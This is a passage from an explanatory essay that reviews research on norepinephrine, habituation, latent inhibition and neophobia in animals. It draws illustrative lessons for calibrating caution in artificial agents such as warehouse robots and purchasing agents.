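Even so, the study challenges the idea that norepinephrine broadcasts a single alarm. Locus coeruleus cells seemed to behave alike, which is partly why Yu and Dayan proposed that norepinephrine signals a failure of the whole model. The near-universal response to the go cue still fits a general alert. The signal that reaches the frontal cortex after an outcome fits less well, because it is higher for good surprises than for bad ones. When a mouse's favorite tube stops giving rewards, the mouse has good reason to doubt its model, yet this signal is low. The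 brain may still track unexpected uncertainty, but it now looks unlikely that a single norepinephrine level means the same thing everywhere.

The higher activity on switching trials is consistent with both network reset and adaptive gain, so the study isn't evidence for one over the other. It makes the rat results less surprising, though, because silencing the whole nucleus would remove signals that normally go to different places at different times.

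### Learning faster is not slowing down

A reset makes an agent rely less on its old model and learn faster from new evidence, but neither change makes it more cautious. Adaptive gain may even make it less cautious, since exploring means trying things the agent has not tried lately. Yu and Dayan's learner waits ten trials after it detects a change before it picks a new color, but they built in that wait as an assumption, and waiting does no harm in their task.

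*Fast adaptation to rule switching using neuronal surprise* (Barry and Gerstner, 2024) describes an artificial network that learns fast without any restraint. The network receives a series of pictures of rooms in an apartment whose layout sometimes changes. The prediction excites one group of simulated cells and the picture that arrives inhibits them, while in a second group the reverse happens. Excitation and inhibition largely cancel when the prediction is right, but activity rises when it is wrong, and this surprise signal speeds up learning throughout the network.

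The network takes no actions, so its mistakes do no harm. A warehouse robot that learned this way would adapt to a new layout quickly, but in the meantime it might drive at full speed through aisles that no longer matched what it had learned. Some agents are restrained by a penalty for surprise. A simpler method is to restrict an agent's actions more as its uncertainty rises.

Yu and Dayan use a formula for how much a learner should rely on its arrow that would serve as a starting point:

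$$\text{Trust} = (1 - ACh) \times (1 - NE)$$

In the worked example, trust in the 90 percent arrow falls from 0.89 to 0.40 after three misses, while trust in the 60 percent arrow stays at about 0.59. If the robot multiplied its top speed of 2 meters per second by its trust in its map, it would slow from about 1.8 to 0.8 meters per second after three failed predictions with the reliable map. With the noisy map, it would stay at about 1.2 meters per second.

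The permanently lower speed is useful because the robot with the noisy map may take a long time to detect that the aisles have changed, so it needs some caution before any alarm goes off. A better sensor, or a person who tells the robot that the shelves have moved, would help more than a lower alarm threshold, which would mostly add false alarms.

The robot also needs a way to regain its speed. In Yu and Dayan's simulations, a new guess starts with 30 percent doubt, which falls as its predictions succeed, so a speed limit tied to that doubt would lift gradually. The robot should keep the old map in the meantime, because the staff might put the shelves back. Barry and Gerstner give a larger version of their network several modules, which protect old rules from being overwritten as long as the modules outnumber the rules.

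## Repeated exposure: how caution fades when nothing bad happens

A robot that has slowed down because its predictions failed needs evidence before it speeds up again. For most animals, that evidence is repeated contact without harm. The resulting decline in response is called habituation, and it does not require a brain. In *Habituation as optimal filtering*, Gershman (2024) gives the example of *Mimosa*, a plant that closes its leaflets when touched. After enough harmless touches the leaflets stay open, which benefits the plant because closing them interferes with photosynthesis.

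Some mice never relax around a new object because they stay too far away to gather enough evidence that it is safe.

### What repetition does

Thompson and Spencer published nine characteristics of habituation in 1966 (listed in Florida State University's *Characteristics of Habituation*). Rankin and colleagues revised them in 2009 and added a tenth, that some effects last for hours, days or weeks. Researchers still disagree about what causes habituation, but the list has caused little controversy, according to *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation* (Uribe-Bahamonde, Becerra and colleagues, 2019).

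The response usually drops steeply at first and then levels off. It drops faster when the stimulus is weak or frequent, and a very intense stimulus may produce no decline.

After a break in exposure, the response recovers at least partly. It then falls faster in the next series, which shows that the animal has retained some of what it learned. Further exposures after the response has reached zero can still delay its recovery, so an animal's outward calm doesn't fully show what it has learned.

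Habituation is partly specific to the stimulus. An animal used to one sound responds less to a similar sound than it would to a completely new one, but more than to the familiar one. The 1966 list describes this partial carryover as generalization to other stimuli. As with Vinogradova's rabbits, the specificity helps rule out fatigue.

A strong disturbance can bring the old response back, an effect called dishabituation. Stahlman (2011) let crabs get used to a visual predator stimulus and then played them a noise. Ten seconds at 89 decibels had no significant effect, but 50 seconds at 95 decibels made the crabs withdraw from the predator stimulus again. The second noise was longer and louder, so the difference could have come from duration, volume or both. A disturbance gradually loses this effect if it keeps recurring.

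New events can also change how the brain responds to familiar ones. In *Novelty Influences Dopamine Responses to Conditioned and Unconditioned Aversive Stimuli over Extended Temporal Windows*, Kutlu, Cajigas Gabriel and colleagues (2025) introduced unexpected lights and tones while mice were receiving footshocks. The novelty raised dopamine in the nucleus accumbens and changed the dopamine responses to later cues and shocks.

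### A falling estimate of danger

Gershman explains most of these properties with one calculation. The animal cannot observe directly how dangerous a situation is, so it estimates the danger from noisy signals. The strength of its response is the probability that the true level exceeds a threshold:

$$y = \Phi\left(\frac{\hat{x} - \psi}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here x̂ is the estimated level, σ is the animal's uncertainty about it, and ψ is the threshold. The cumulative normal distribution function Φ turns the result into a probability.

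Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the estimate is 0. With an uncertainty of 1, the response is 31 percent. If repetition cuts the uncertainty to 0.5, the response falls to 16 percent, and at 0.25 it falls to 2 percent. The response falls because the animal becomes surer of its estimate, which stays at 0. If the estimate were 0.7, above the threshold, the same fall in uncertainty from 1 to 0.25 would raise the response from 58 to 79 percent. Animals do respond more and more to some intense stimuli, an effect psychologists call sensitization.

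The situation might change during a break, so uncertainty grows again and the response recovers. Rapid repetition usually makes the response decline more steeply, but when Davis gave rats the same test after rapid or slow repetition of sounds, the rats that had heard them at the slower rate responded less. The model helps explain this result. In the model, rapid repetition lowers uncertainty, which also makes the estimate quicker to update, so the response recovers sooner. A designer should not assume that a hundred safe contacts in one minute are worth as much as a hundred spread over a month.

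Gershman's model describes the function of habituation but not the mechanism that produces it in any particular animal. It also assumes that danger changes smoothly over time, which poorly fits sudden threats such as ambushes.

### Learning that a taste is safe

Animals can't easily tell whether a new food is safe, because the harm from eating it may come long after the meal. Rats drink little of a new flavor at first and more once it has had no ill effects. In *Increased N-Ethylmaleimide-Sensitive Factor Expression in Amygdala and Perirhinal Cortex during Habituation of Taste Neophobia*, seven rats drank a saccharin solution on six successive days. On the first day, they drank less of it than they had drunk of plain water beforehand. Their intake was higher on each of the next five days than on the first, so one safe session was enough to raise it measurably.

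According to *Scopolamine infusion in the basolateral amygdala after saccharin intake induces conditioned taste avoidance in rats* (2024), intake usually levels off by the fourth or fifth exposure. After rats drank saccharin, the researchers infused a drug that blocks one class of acetylcholine receptors into the basolateral amygdala, a region involved in learning about harm. The rats' preference for saccharin fell from 59 to 6 percent when the infusion followed the second exposure, and from 62 to 16 percent when it followed the fifth, so three more safe drinks did little to prevent this drop. The result shows that a familiar taste can quickly become one to avoid, although infusing a drug into the amygdala is not the same as food poisoning.

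*Transforming experiences* (2023), a review of how brains revise memories, treats the fading of taste neophobia as the gradual updating of a memory. It reports that damage to the hippocampus or the perirhinal cortex affects both the initial wariness and its decline.

### Latent inhibition

Harmless exposure to a stimulus can also slow an animal's learning when that stimulus later becomes dangerous. In 1959, Lubow and Moore trained sheep and goats to lift a leg in response to a signal. *Human latent inhibition* (Byrom, Msetfi and Murphy, 2018) reports that the animals needed 26 trials to learn with a signal they had already met 10 times without consequence, compared with 19 for a new signal. Lubow and Moore called this slower learning latent inhibition.

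Perry, John and colleagues (2025), in *Adolescent male and female rats show enhanced latent inhibition*, tested the effect using fear conditioning. On the first day, half the rats heard 45 harmless tones and the others spent the same 19 minutes in the chamber in silence. On the second day, every rat received three tones that ended in a shock. On the third day, they heard the tone 20 times without shocks.

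On the third day, adolescent males that had heard the harmless tones froze 37 to 70 percentage points less than those that had not (95 percent confidence interval). In adult males the difference was between 0.4 and 31 points. Adolescent females also showed a clear effect, but adult females showed none in the final test. The females received stronger shocks, so their results cannot be compared directly with the males'. The adolescent males that had heard the tones reacted more strongly to the shocks, so dulled pain cannot explain why they froze less.

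The number of harmless exposures needed to produce latent inhibition depends on the procedure. In *Reduced dopamine function within the medial shell of the nucleus accumbens enhances latent inhibition*, Nelson, Thur and colleagues (2011) gave rats 10 harmless exposures to a noise, as many as Lubow and Moore had used, and found no latent inhibition in their control animals.

Some of the apparent slowness may also be ordinary habituation. A new tone makes a rat pause even before any shock. Jordan, Todd and colleagues (2015), in *Habituation, latent inhibition, and extinction*, measured how much a stimulus reduced rats' licking. They found that this initial pause accounted for the whole difference between exposed and unexposed rats on the first conditioning trial.

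The human evidence is weaker. Byrom and colleagues examined 59 studies of adults, and 52 reported some slowing of learning. They concluded that none had the controls needed to attribute the slowing to exposure alone. People usually need instructions, and most experiments also give them another task during the harmless exposures. That task may itself affect later learning.

### Less attention or a competing memory

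On one account, an animal pays less attention to a stimulus that never leads to anything, so it learns little when the stimulus starts to signal danger. On another, the animal learns about the danger normally, but its earlier memory that the stimulus had no consequences competes with the new one and holds back the response.

Take two animals that meet a rustle in the grass. One has heard it 20 times without harm and the other has never heard it. From now on, a predator follows every rustle. A simple rule for the attention account is

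$$V_{\text{new}} = V + \alpha(1 - V)$$

where V is the strength of the learned link between rustle and predator, from 0 to 1, and α is attention to the rustle. Let α be 0.3 for the inexperienced animal and 0.1 for the experienced one, and let each animal flee once V reaches 50 percent.

For the competing-memory account, suppose each animal estimates the chance of harm from everything it remembers. It treats a new sound as if it had already met ten like it, one of them harmful, so its estimate is

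$$H = \frac{1 + \text{harmful rustles}}{10 + \text{all rustles}}$$

and it flees once H reaches 20 percent. The numbers are invented.

| Attacks so far | V, no earlier exposure | V, 20 harmless exposures | H, no earlier exposure | H, 20 harmless exposures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 3% |
| 1 | 30% | 10% | 18% | 6% |
| 2 | **51%** | 19% | **25%** | 9% |
| 3 | 66% | 27% | 31% | 12% |
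| 5 | 83% | 41% | 40% | 17% |
| 6 | 88% | 47% | 44% | 19% |
| 7 | 92% | **52%** | 47% | **22%** |

Under both rules, the inexperienced animal flees after two attacks and the experienced one after seven, if it survives that many. The delay alone is therefore not enough to determine which rule the animals follow.

Moving the experienced animal to a new meadow after its third attack might distinguish the two rules. Suppose the animal remembers harmless rustles only in the old meadow but remembers the attacks everywhere. Under the second rule, it then draws on three attacks and no harmless rustles in the new meadow, so H jumps from 12 to 31 percent and the animal flees. Under the attention rule, it has learned too little from the attacks, and V stays at 27 percent in any meadow.

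Some experiments have found hidden learning of this kind. Byrom and colleagues cite work in which latent inhibition weakened when the animals encountered the outcome in a different place, or spent time in the original place without the stimulus. Other experiments found no effect of place.

Recordings from mice give more support to the idea that the brain changes how it processes the stimulus. Kutlu (2022) found that new, neutral cues triggered dopamine release in the core of the nucleus accumbens, and that this release changed as the mice habituated. Using light to alter the dopamine response during the harmless exposures could strengthen or weaken later learning. Latent inhibition evidently depends partly on what happens in the brain before the animal has any danger to learn about.

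But repeated exposure may also teach an animal that a stimulus signals safety, not just that it can be ignored. Liberal, Rodríguez and Hall (2021), in *Assessing the inhibitory properties of a latent inhibitor in flavor-aversion learning*, gave rats one flavor repeatedly, mixed each time with a different new flavor. This slowed later aversion learning as much as 16 exposures to the flavor alone. The flavor then also reduced the rats' avoidance of another flavor they had learned to dislike. A flavor the rats merely ignored should not have had that effect, so under these conditions they seem to have learned that it meant safety.

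The two accounts can both be right. *Inhibitory properties of a latent inhibitor after its compound preexposure with several novel stimuli* (2025) proposes that a new stimulus initially comes with an expectation that something may happen. Harmless exposure extinguishes this expectation, and attention to the stimulus falls with it. This fits the mouse at the toy block fairly well, because it explains why the mouse is cautious before anything has gone wrong.

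### Safe here, but not there

People who no longer hear the clock in their bedroom may hear it again when they move it to the living room. In Wagner's theory of habituation, which Uribe-Bahamonde and colleagues turned into simulations, recent repetition weakens the response for a while. Over a longer period, the place comes to remind the animal of the stimulus, so the animal expects it there and reacts less. A new place lacks that reminder, so the response can return.

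Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti (2021), in *Context-Specific Habituation*, review tests of this prediction. Crabs that had stopped fleeing from a paddle moving overhead fled again in different surroundings if the passes in training had been 171 seconds apart, but not if there had been no gap between them. Newly hatched chicks stopped running when they heard a loud sound, but did so less and less as it was repeated. They kept more of this habituation in a new setting the more features it shared with the old one.

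Other responses do not depend on place in this way. Rats and mice that have stopped startling at a sound stay habituated when moved to a new place. Rats that have lost their wariness of a new flavor also stay habituated in a second place, as long as they have had time to get used to that place. Without that time they become warier of the flavor, since a strange place makes an animal warier of everything in it. Hall and Channell similarly found that rats that had stopped turning toward a flashing light turned toward it again in a new chamber, but not in one they already knew.

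Whether habituation carries over to a new place may depend on how much the stimulus matters to the animal. In one experiment, rats got used to another rat's distress squeal and no longer stopped drinking when they heard it. This habituation did not carry over to a new place, whereas habituation to an artificial sound with similar acoustics did.

Habituation also seems to be tied to place by a separate mechanism, which an animal can lose while still habituating. Crabs given a drug that blocks protein synthesis before training still habituated, but they then ignored the paddle everywhere. Worms with a mutation in one receptor gene also showed normal long-term habituation, but it did not depend on context. An artificial agent built with only the mechanism that lowers the response would, like those crabs, carry its reduced caution into every setting.

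### Wild animals that no longer fear people

Wild animals living near people provide a large, uncontrolled test of habituation. Biologists often measure flight initiation distance, which is how close a person can get before the animal flees. *Effect of human recreation on bird anti-predatory response* (2018) found that birds let people get closer in forests near cities than in similar forests with fewer visitors. The birds may have habituated to people, or bolder birds may have settled where there were more people.

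*How Nature-Based Tourism Might Increase Prey Vulnerability to Predators* (Geffroy and colleagues, 2015) warned that animals used to tourists could become easier prey. Tourists may drive predators away, and prey may then lose their defensive habits. Animals that grow bold around people may also become bold in general. Science News' *Ecotourism could bring new dangers to animals* noted at the time that the argument was mostly theory, with few examples of direct harm.

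Fitzgerald and Stronza (2016) objected that domestic animals, which people have bred for tameness, quickly regain their defenses when they go wild. They attributed the shorter flight distances in tourist areas to a lack of hunting, and argued that tourism protects far more animals than it endangers. Geffroy and colleagues replied that flight distances near people were short even where there had been no hunting to begin with. They also cited an experiment in which pigeons that were bolder and more docile with people fell victim to birds of prey more often. The experiment is evidence that boldness is risky, but not that habituation causes it, because the pigeons may have been bold all along. Geffroy and colleagues agreed that nobody had properly tested in the wild whether habituation to people transfers to predators.

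Later work supports parts of the argument but does not settle it. *Non‐exploitative human disturbance provides shelter for prey from predator* (2023) found that human presence reduced the risk from predators in an area with hunting restrictions, but the study was short and small, and it did not show that the sheltered prey would be worse off if the predators came back. Arlinghaus, Alós and colleagues (2016), in *Consumptive Tourism Causes Timidity, Rather Than Boldness, Syndromes*, add that tourists who hunt and fish make animals more timid.

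There is better evidence that habituation puts animals in danger from other people. Geffroy and colleagues cite gorillas in the Democratic Republic of the Congo that were more vulnerable to poachers after becoming used to humans. *Maternal human habituation enhances sons' risk of human-caused mortality in a large carnivore, brown bears* (2020) found that people were more likely to kill the sons of mother bears that were habituated to people. These animals only had to treat a dangerous person like the harmless ones they had met before, rather than extend their tolerance of people to leopards.

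### What a clean record is worth to an agent

A warehouse robot that has passed the same crate 200 times can reasonably lower its hazard estimate and pass at full speed. It should still check the crate each time, because the crate may have started leaking, and a less attentive robot could miss the leak. Animals have limited attention, so they probably have to reduce both their caution and their attention as an object becomes familiar. A robot with a spare camera can move less cautiously while still monitoring the crate as closely as before.

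If an agent has to give familiar things less attention to save computation, a surprise should restore that attention at once. In the rustle example, suppose the first attack raised the experienced animal's α from 0.1 back to 0.3. V would then be 10 percent after one attack, 37 percent after two and 56 percent after three, so the animal would flee after three attacks instead of seven. Restoring attention after the first harm still doesn't help if that harm is irreversible.

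For serious harms, a clean record also has to be very long before it justifies relaxing. With the rule for H, 20 safe contacts reduce the estimate from 10 to about 3 percent, and reaching 0.01 percent would take 9,990 safe contacts. An agent that relaxes after 20 contacts because a rat does would be applying a schedule suited to saccharin to much more serious risks.

The spread of trust also needs a limit. In Gershman's model, evidence about one stimulus counts for less the more another differs from it. Suppose an agent is certain that a familiar container has a danger level of 0. With Gershman's settings, the agent's response to another container is 14 percent at a distance of half a unit in feature space, 26 percent at one unit, and 31 percent at two units, the same as for something completely new. The designer has to decide which features count toward this distance. If location, user and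 permissions don't count, the agent will treat a file operation that was safe in a test folder as equally safe on a live server.

None of these calculations protects an agent from someone who behaves well to gain its trust and exploit it later. Suppose a purchasing agent assigns a new supplier an 80 percent chance of being honest, a 15 percent chance of being careless and causing a problem in one order out of ten, and a 5 percent chance of being a fraudster waiting for a large order. Twenty small orders then go smoothly. A careless supplier would manage that only 12 percent of the time, so the chance that this one is careless drops to about 2 percent, and the chance that it is honest rises to 92 percent. But a fraudster would also have delivered all 20 orders, so the chance of fraud rises slightly, to nearly 6 percent, because carelessness has become less likely.

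A formula that only counted safe contacts would have kept lowering the hazard estimate and approved the large order. The agent should instead estimate how likely the same record would be if the supplier were planning to cheat. If a dishonest supplier would be just as likely to produce that record as an honest one, more small orders will not help. The agent then needs either evidence that a fraudster could not easily produce, such as confirmation from an independent source, or a cap on order size that good behavior alone cannot lift.

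## Comparisons across species: when fear of novelty pays

The purchasing agent needs a cap on order size because one large fraud could cost far more than many small delays. Animals face a similar imbalance. A small bird that pauses needlessly loses a few seconds of feeding, but one that fails to notice a hawk may be killed.

Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, gives a rule for such cases. The cost of responding, C_R, falls on the animal whether or not the danger is real. Failing to respond to a real danger costs C_D. If the response gives complete protection, the animal should respond whenever the chance of danger, p, satisfies

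$$p > \frac{C_R}{C_D}$$

If an unnoticed danger is 100 times as harmful to an animal as a pause, pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance of danger exceeds 1 percent. At that threshold, 99 out of 100 pauses are false alarms, but pausing is not a mistake. The share of false alarms falls when the signs of danger are stronger, though most pauses can still be unnecessary.

The threshold moves with either cost, as these invented figures show.

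| Situation | Cost of a pause | Cost of an unnoticed danger | Pause when the chance of danger exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| Deadlier danger | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Milder danger | 1 | 10 | 10% |
| Hungry animal that can't afford to miss food | 20 | 100 | 20% |

Protection is rarely complete. If a pause prevented only half the harm, the threshold in the starting case would double to 2 percent.

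Error management theory rests on the same reasoning. Haselton and Buss (2000) proposed it in *Error Management Theory* to explain biases in how men and women judge each other's intentions. They argued that when one kind of mistake had long done more harm than the other, minds evolved to err toward the less harmful one. Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues (2013), in *The evolution of error*, found similar arguments in fields from medicine to international relations. Animal behavior researchers call their version the life-dinner principle, since an animal loses less by missing a meal than by being eaten.

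### How common danger is

The chance of danger depends on what the animal perceives and on how common danger is to begin with. Signal detection theory separates the two. If b is the share of unfamiliar things that are dangerous, a sign justifies a pause when

$$\frac{P(\text{sign} \mid \text{danger})}{P(\text{sign} \mid \text{no danger})} > \frac{1-b}{b} \times \frac{C_R}{C_D - C_R}$$

Suppose pausing sets an animal back 1 unit, and failing to pause before something dangerous sets it back 100. If one unfamiliar thing in 1,000 is dangerous, the animal should pause only when it perceives a sign at least ten times as common among dangerous things as among harmless ones. If one in 20 is dangerous, it should pause by default and go on only when it perceives a sign about five times as common among harmless things as among dangerous ones.

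More danger does not always call for more caution. In *The erroneous signals of detection theory*, Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues (2017) modeled an animal that repeatedly chooses between foraging and fleeing. It uses one unit of energy per step and gains two by foraging. It dies if it runs out of energy or forages while a predator is present, and it can breed once it has ten units.

Suppose an animal has five units of energy and predators are present on 10 percent of steps. If it flees, it drops to four units and has an 86 percent chance of living to breed. If it forages safely, it rises to six and has a 90 percent chance. It should flee when the chance that a predator is present exceeds about 5 percent. If predators become more common at every step, however, the animal should wait for a stronger sign before it flees, because each missed meal means another foraging trip under the same danger,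 and an animal that keeps fleeing will starve.

The usual result holds again if fleeing doesn't drain the animal's reserves. An animal also has good reason to wait if the danger is likely to pass soon.

### A test of 136 bird species

If the drawbacks of neophobia matter, species with different ways of life should differ in how neophobic they are. Few earlier studies had used the same method on many species. *A large-scale study across the avian clade identifies ecological drivers of neophobia* (Miller, Šlipogor and colleagues, 2025) reports results from the ManyBirds Project, in which 129 collaborators tested 1,439 birds of 136 species.

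Each bird received familiar food in a familiar bowl, once without a new object and once with one 10 to 20 centimeters away. The object was a third to half the bird's size, partly shiny, and colored blue, yellow, green and red. It had no eye-like parts, to avoid resembling a predator. The neophobia score was the extra time the bird took to touch the food when the object was there. In the first round, 65 percent of the birds touched the food beside the object.

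Some birds repeated the test with other objects about two weeks apart. Lasting differences between individuals accounted for about 52 percent of the variation in how long birds took with an object present. Without an object, the figure was 43 percent, so some of this consistency probably reflects how eagerly each bird feeds rather than how it reacts to novelty.

Diet and migration both predicted the scores. Miller and colleagues sorted foods into seven categories, and species scored about 62 seconds lower for each extra category in their diet (95 percent credible interval 13 to 109). Species that stay in one area scored about 136 seconds lower than migrants (6 to 275). Both estimates account for similarities between related species.

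The findings bear on two compatible hypotheses that grew out of the ornithologist Russell Greenberg's work. According to the *neophobia threshold hypothesis*, wariness keeps a species' way of life narrow by discouraging it from trying new foods and places. Specialists should then be more neophobic than generalists, as the diet result suggests. According to the *dangerous niche hypothesis*, neophobia is protective, so it should be stronger in species that use risky or unfamiliar places. Migrants are one example, because they pass through many places without time to learn the local dangers.

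The evidence on diet is stronger than the evidence on migration. Miller and colleagues analyzed the difference between feeding times with and without the object, and also analyzed the two times separately. In the second analysis, the object still delayed specialists clearly more than generalists, but its extra effect on migrants was no longer statistically clear. Migrants were slower to feed even without an object. The same analysis is less convincing on habitat. Miller and colleagues conclude that species using fewer habitats were more neophobic, but the coefficient they report has the opposite sign.

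Other predictions failed. Neither body mass nor a species' use of places altered by people had a detectable effect. However, an earlier comparison of ten species in the crow family had found less neophobia in those that use urban habitats, according to *Development of cognition in corvids*. The link with diet may not extend to mammals. *Neophobia in 10 ungulate species* tested the opposite prediction, that hoofed animals with broader diets would be more neophobic, and found no support for it. Either prediction is plausible, because an animal that eats many foods has more to gain from trying new ones but also more chances to be poisoned.

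About 90 percent of the ManyBirds subjects lived in laboratories or zoos, so many birds of migratory species may never have migrated. Even a perfect correlation across species would not establish the cause. Neophobia may keep a species' diet narrow, or a narrow diet may favor neophobia because specialists meet fewer new things and have less to gain from them. A third trait could also affect both.

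### Wariness that danger switches on

Experiments that change an animal's exposure to danger can show more directly what causes its fear of novelty. In *Patterns of predator neophobia*, Crane and Ferrari (2017) combined studies of how animals react to new places, objects and smells that might signal an unknown predator. They separated *baseline neophobia*, which animals show without treatment, from *induced neophobia*, which appears after a treatment such as exposure to predation risk or social isolation.

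| | Baseline neophobia | Induced neophobia |
|---|---|---|
| Type of animal | Stronger in birds and mammals | Similar across groups |
| Position in the food chain | Weaker in animals higher up | Weaker in animals higher up |
| Background | Weaker in wild-caught than in captive-reared animals | Similar in both |
| Type of novelty | Stronger toward new places | Similar across types |

Induced neophobia was weaker in animals near the top of the food chain. This fits the trade-off between caution's benefits and drawbacks, since these animals have fewer predators to fear. Induced neophobia was also weaker in juveniles. Brain lesions induced stronger neophobia than predation risk did, so a rise in wariness isn't always a sensible response to danger.

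Induced neophobia can appear within days. *Living in a risky world* describes an experiment that exposed fish and amphibian larvae several times a day to chemicals from injured members of their own species. After four days, the animals reacted with fright to any new smell, while those kept at low risk did not. *Background predation risk induces anxiety-like behaviour and predator neophobia in zebrafish* (Thapa, Salahinejad and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar effect. Poor information about risk may also contribute to neophobia. In a field experiment on wild guppies, described in *Microhabitat conditions drive uncertainty of risk and shape neophobic responses*, Feyten, Ramnarine and Brown (2023) found that wariness depended partly on water speed and the complexity of the surroundings, which can affect how much a fish learns about local risks.

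Some evidence suggests that this wariness helps animals survive. Dorfman and colleagues cite an experiment in which captive fish exposed to predator cues early in life survived better after release into the wild. *Embryonic background risk promotes the survival of tadpoles facing surface predators* reports a similar benefit from exposure before hatching. However, early exposure to risk can also make animals more watchful or less active, so neophobia may not explain all of the benefit.

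These results seem to conflict with the model in which constant danger makes an animal bolder. Trimmer and colleagues cite cichlid fish that reacted less strongly to a chemical alarm cue after living with high risk. One possible explanation is that a fish can hide from an occasional strange smell but can't stay hidden all the time in response to a constant alarm cue.

Induced caution can also outlast its usefulness. Crane, Brown and colleagues (2020) argue in *An ecological framework of neophobia* that an animal can overreact to harmless things when its dangerous surroundings suddenly become safe.

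### The innovation paradox

The species that most readily invent new ways to find food tend to be wary when they first meet an unfamiliar object or food. Biologists call this the innovation paradox, because one might expect such species to be bold about new things.

One explanation is that these animals let others take the first risk. An animal that has watched an experienced companion eat a new food knows more about the danger and can explore with less risk. Waiting is especially useful in species that live long and reproduce slowly, because an animal that dies early loses more future offspring.

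Individual birds can combine wariness with curiosity too. *Coping with Uncertainty* compared eight Galápagos woodpecker finches from a dry, unpredictable zone with ten from a more stable one. A loudspeaker near the food delayed the dry-zone birds more than the others. But when the researchers put a toy car in each aviary, six of the eight dry-zone birds touched it within half an hour, compared with two of the ten others.

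Company can make animals more cautious. In the ManyBirds data, birds tested in groups were more neophobic than birds tested alone. Miller and colleagues suggest that each bird may have waited for another to go first, picked up on the others' alarm, or been unable to reach food that a dominant bird controlled. They also cite house sparrows that took longer to approach new things beside a neophobic companion, but not beside a calm one.

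If the same explanation is right, captivity should make animals bolder, because they can also learn from the people around them what is safe. This is hard to reconcile with Crane and Ferrari's finding that captive-reared animals were warier than wild-caught ones. However, their analysis concerned possible predators, and an animal used to its keepers may still have little experience of strange places.

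### What neophobia tests measure

The behavioral ecologist Alison Greggor and her colleagues have criticized neophobia tests for measuring several things at once. A bird that waits before feeding beside a new object may be afraid of the object, busy examining it, or not hungry.

In *Behavioral flexibility in an invasive bird is independent of other behaviors*, grackles often failed to come to a table with a new object on it, but they also stayed away in many trials without one, so the object may not explain every absence. The ManyBirds team partly corrected for this problem by subtracting the time birds took when there was no object. Subtraction can't correct for differences in what the object means to each species. Fruit-eating birds, for instance, may find bright colors attractive.

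When one population is warier than another, the animals may have inherited the difference or learned it. Dorfman and colleagues propose raising animals from both populations in the same laboratory. If the difference remains, it is probably inherited. If it disappears, researchers can give both groups the same bad experiences and see whether one becomes warier than the other. In earlier experiments, domesticated rats and birds were less neophobic than wild ones raised in the same conditions, which suggests that breeding had changed them.

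### Setting an agent's threshold

An engineer could make a warehouse robot cautious by having it overestimate danger, or by having it estimate danger accurately and stop even when the danger is low. This is McKay and Efferson's distinction between biased beliefs and biased behavior. Johnson and colleagues suggest that evolution may have favored biased beliefs because they took fewer resources and worked faster, or were easier to build from existing brain machinery. An engineer, by contrast, is freer to keep the robot's estimate accurate.

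Suppose an unfamiliar object has a 0.5 percent chance of being hazardous, but the robot's estimate is inflated to 5 percent. If a pause is a loss of 1 and an accident a loss of 1,000, the robot should stop when the chance of a hazard exceeds 0.1 percent, so it rightly stops with either estimate. In a busy aisle, where a pause holds up other robots and the loss is 20, the threshold rises to 2 percent. The robot would then continue if it used the accurate estimate but stop needlessly if it used the inflated one. The loss from an accident has to include harm to bystanders, which an animal has no general reason to take into account.

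A robot's caution should match the risk in the building where it works. Suppose one unfamiliar object in 1,000 is hazardous in a furniture warehouse, and one in 20 in a chemical store. A robot that waits for as much evidence of danger in the chemical store as it would in the warehouse will miss hazards. If it raises its estimate of the risk for the chemical store, it has to lower it again when it returns to the warehouse. Otherwise it will keep stopping at harmless boxes, like an animal that keeps its defenses after the danger has gone.

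A report from another robot can make a pause unnecessary. Suppose a new kind of container has a 3 percent chance of being hazardous and the robot stops above 1 percent. Another robot reports that it has moved one without trouble. If a hazardous container can be moved without trouble 20 percent of the time and a harmless one always can, the chance of a hazard falls to about 0.6 percent and the robot can proceed. But ten such reports from robots with the same faulty sensor might provide little more evidence than one, because all ten could have missed the same leak. And if every robot waits for another to go first, as the birds in groups may have done, the fleet will learn nothing until someone inspects the container.

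## Models fitted to individual mice: caution as a calculation

An animal can get stuck when its caution keeps it from finding out that something is harmless. Nine of the 26 mice that Akiti and colleagues watched around a new object never relaxed. There are two competing models of why, and both treat the mouse's caution as the result of a calculation.

### Twenty-six mice and a new object

Akiti and colleagues put a new object, usually a toy block, near one corner of a familiar arena, as Kamath and colleagues later did with their hungry mice. Akiti's team counted a visit whenever the mouse's nose or tail came within 7 centimeters of the object's center. They called the visit "tail-behind" if the tail never came closer to the object than the nose, and "tail-exposed" if it did.

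All 26 mice made tail-behind visits in the first ten minutes. Some soon began to expose their tails, while others never did. The differences between mice lasted: the time a mouse spent near the object on the first day closely predicted the time it spent there on the second (a correlation of 0.87). The time it had spent in that corner before the object arrived did not predict its time near the object, so the mice did not simply differ in how much they liked the corner.

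In another 15 mice, Akiti and colleagues recorded the surges of dopamine in the tail of the striatum that accompany retreat. Mice with larger surges spent less time near the object and took longer to expose their tails. To test whether the dopamine caused this, the researchers took 17 mice and destroyed the dopamine cells that project to the region. These mice made more tail-exposed visits than 17 mice given a sham operation, but they still kept their tails behind them at first. The signal therefore seems to delay the bolder approach rather than start the caution. Once a mouse had begun to expose its tail, the surges were about the same size on cautious visits as on bold ones, so the signal doesn't trigger retreat from moment to moment.

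### A first guess that spreads backward

In Akiti and colleagues' model-free account, the mouse learns by trial and error, without a world model. It starts with a guess about how threatening the object is, based on how physically striking the object is. Because nothing bad happens, the guess shrinks with every visit. But the mouse decides whether to approach before it reaches the object, and at that earlier point it initially expects no threat. Prediction errors carry the guess back from the object to the point of decision.

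A simplified version with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose each visit moves every expectation halfway toward what comes next. Before its first visit, one mouse guesses a threat of 1 at the object and expects 0 on the way there. After each of its first four visits, its expectation on the way is 0.5, 0.5, 0.375 and 0.25. A second mouse guesses a threat of 2 at the object, so it expects 1 on the way after a single visit. If mice stay away whenever they expect more than 0.6 on the way, the first mouse keeps visiting and relaxes, while the second never goes back and never learns that its guess was wrong.

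The full model also tracks uncertainty. The mouse makes cautious visits until it is confident that the threat is above or below its limit.

This account explains how a mouse can increasingly avoid an object that has done nothing to it, and it gives the dopamine signal a role. Shen and Dayan argue that it doesn't explain why a mouse approaches in the first place, why each visit ends after a few seconds, or why the timid mice still came back occasionally.

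### A danger that grows with every step

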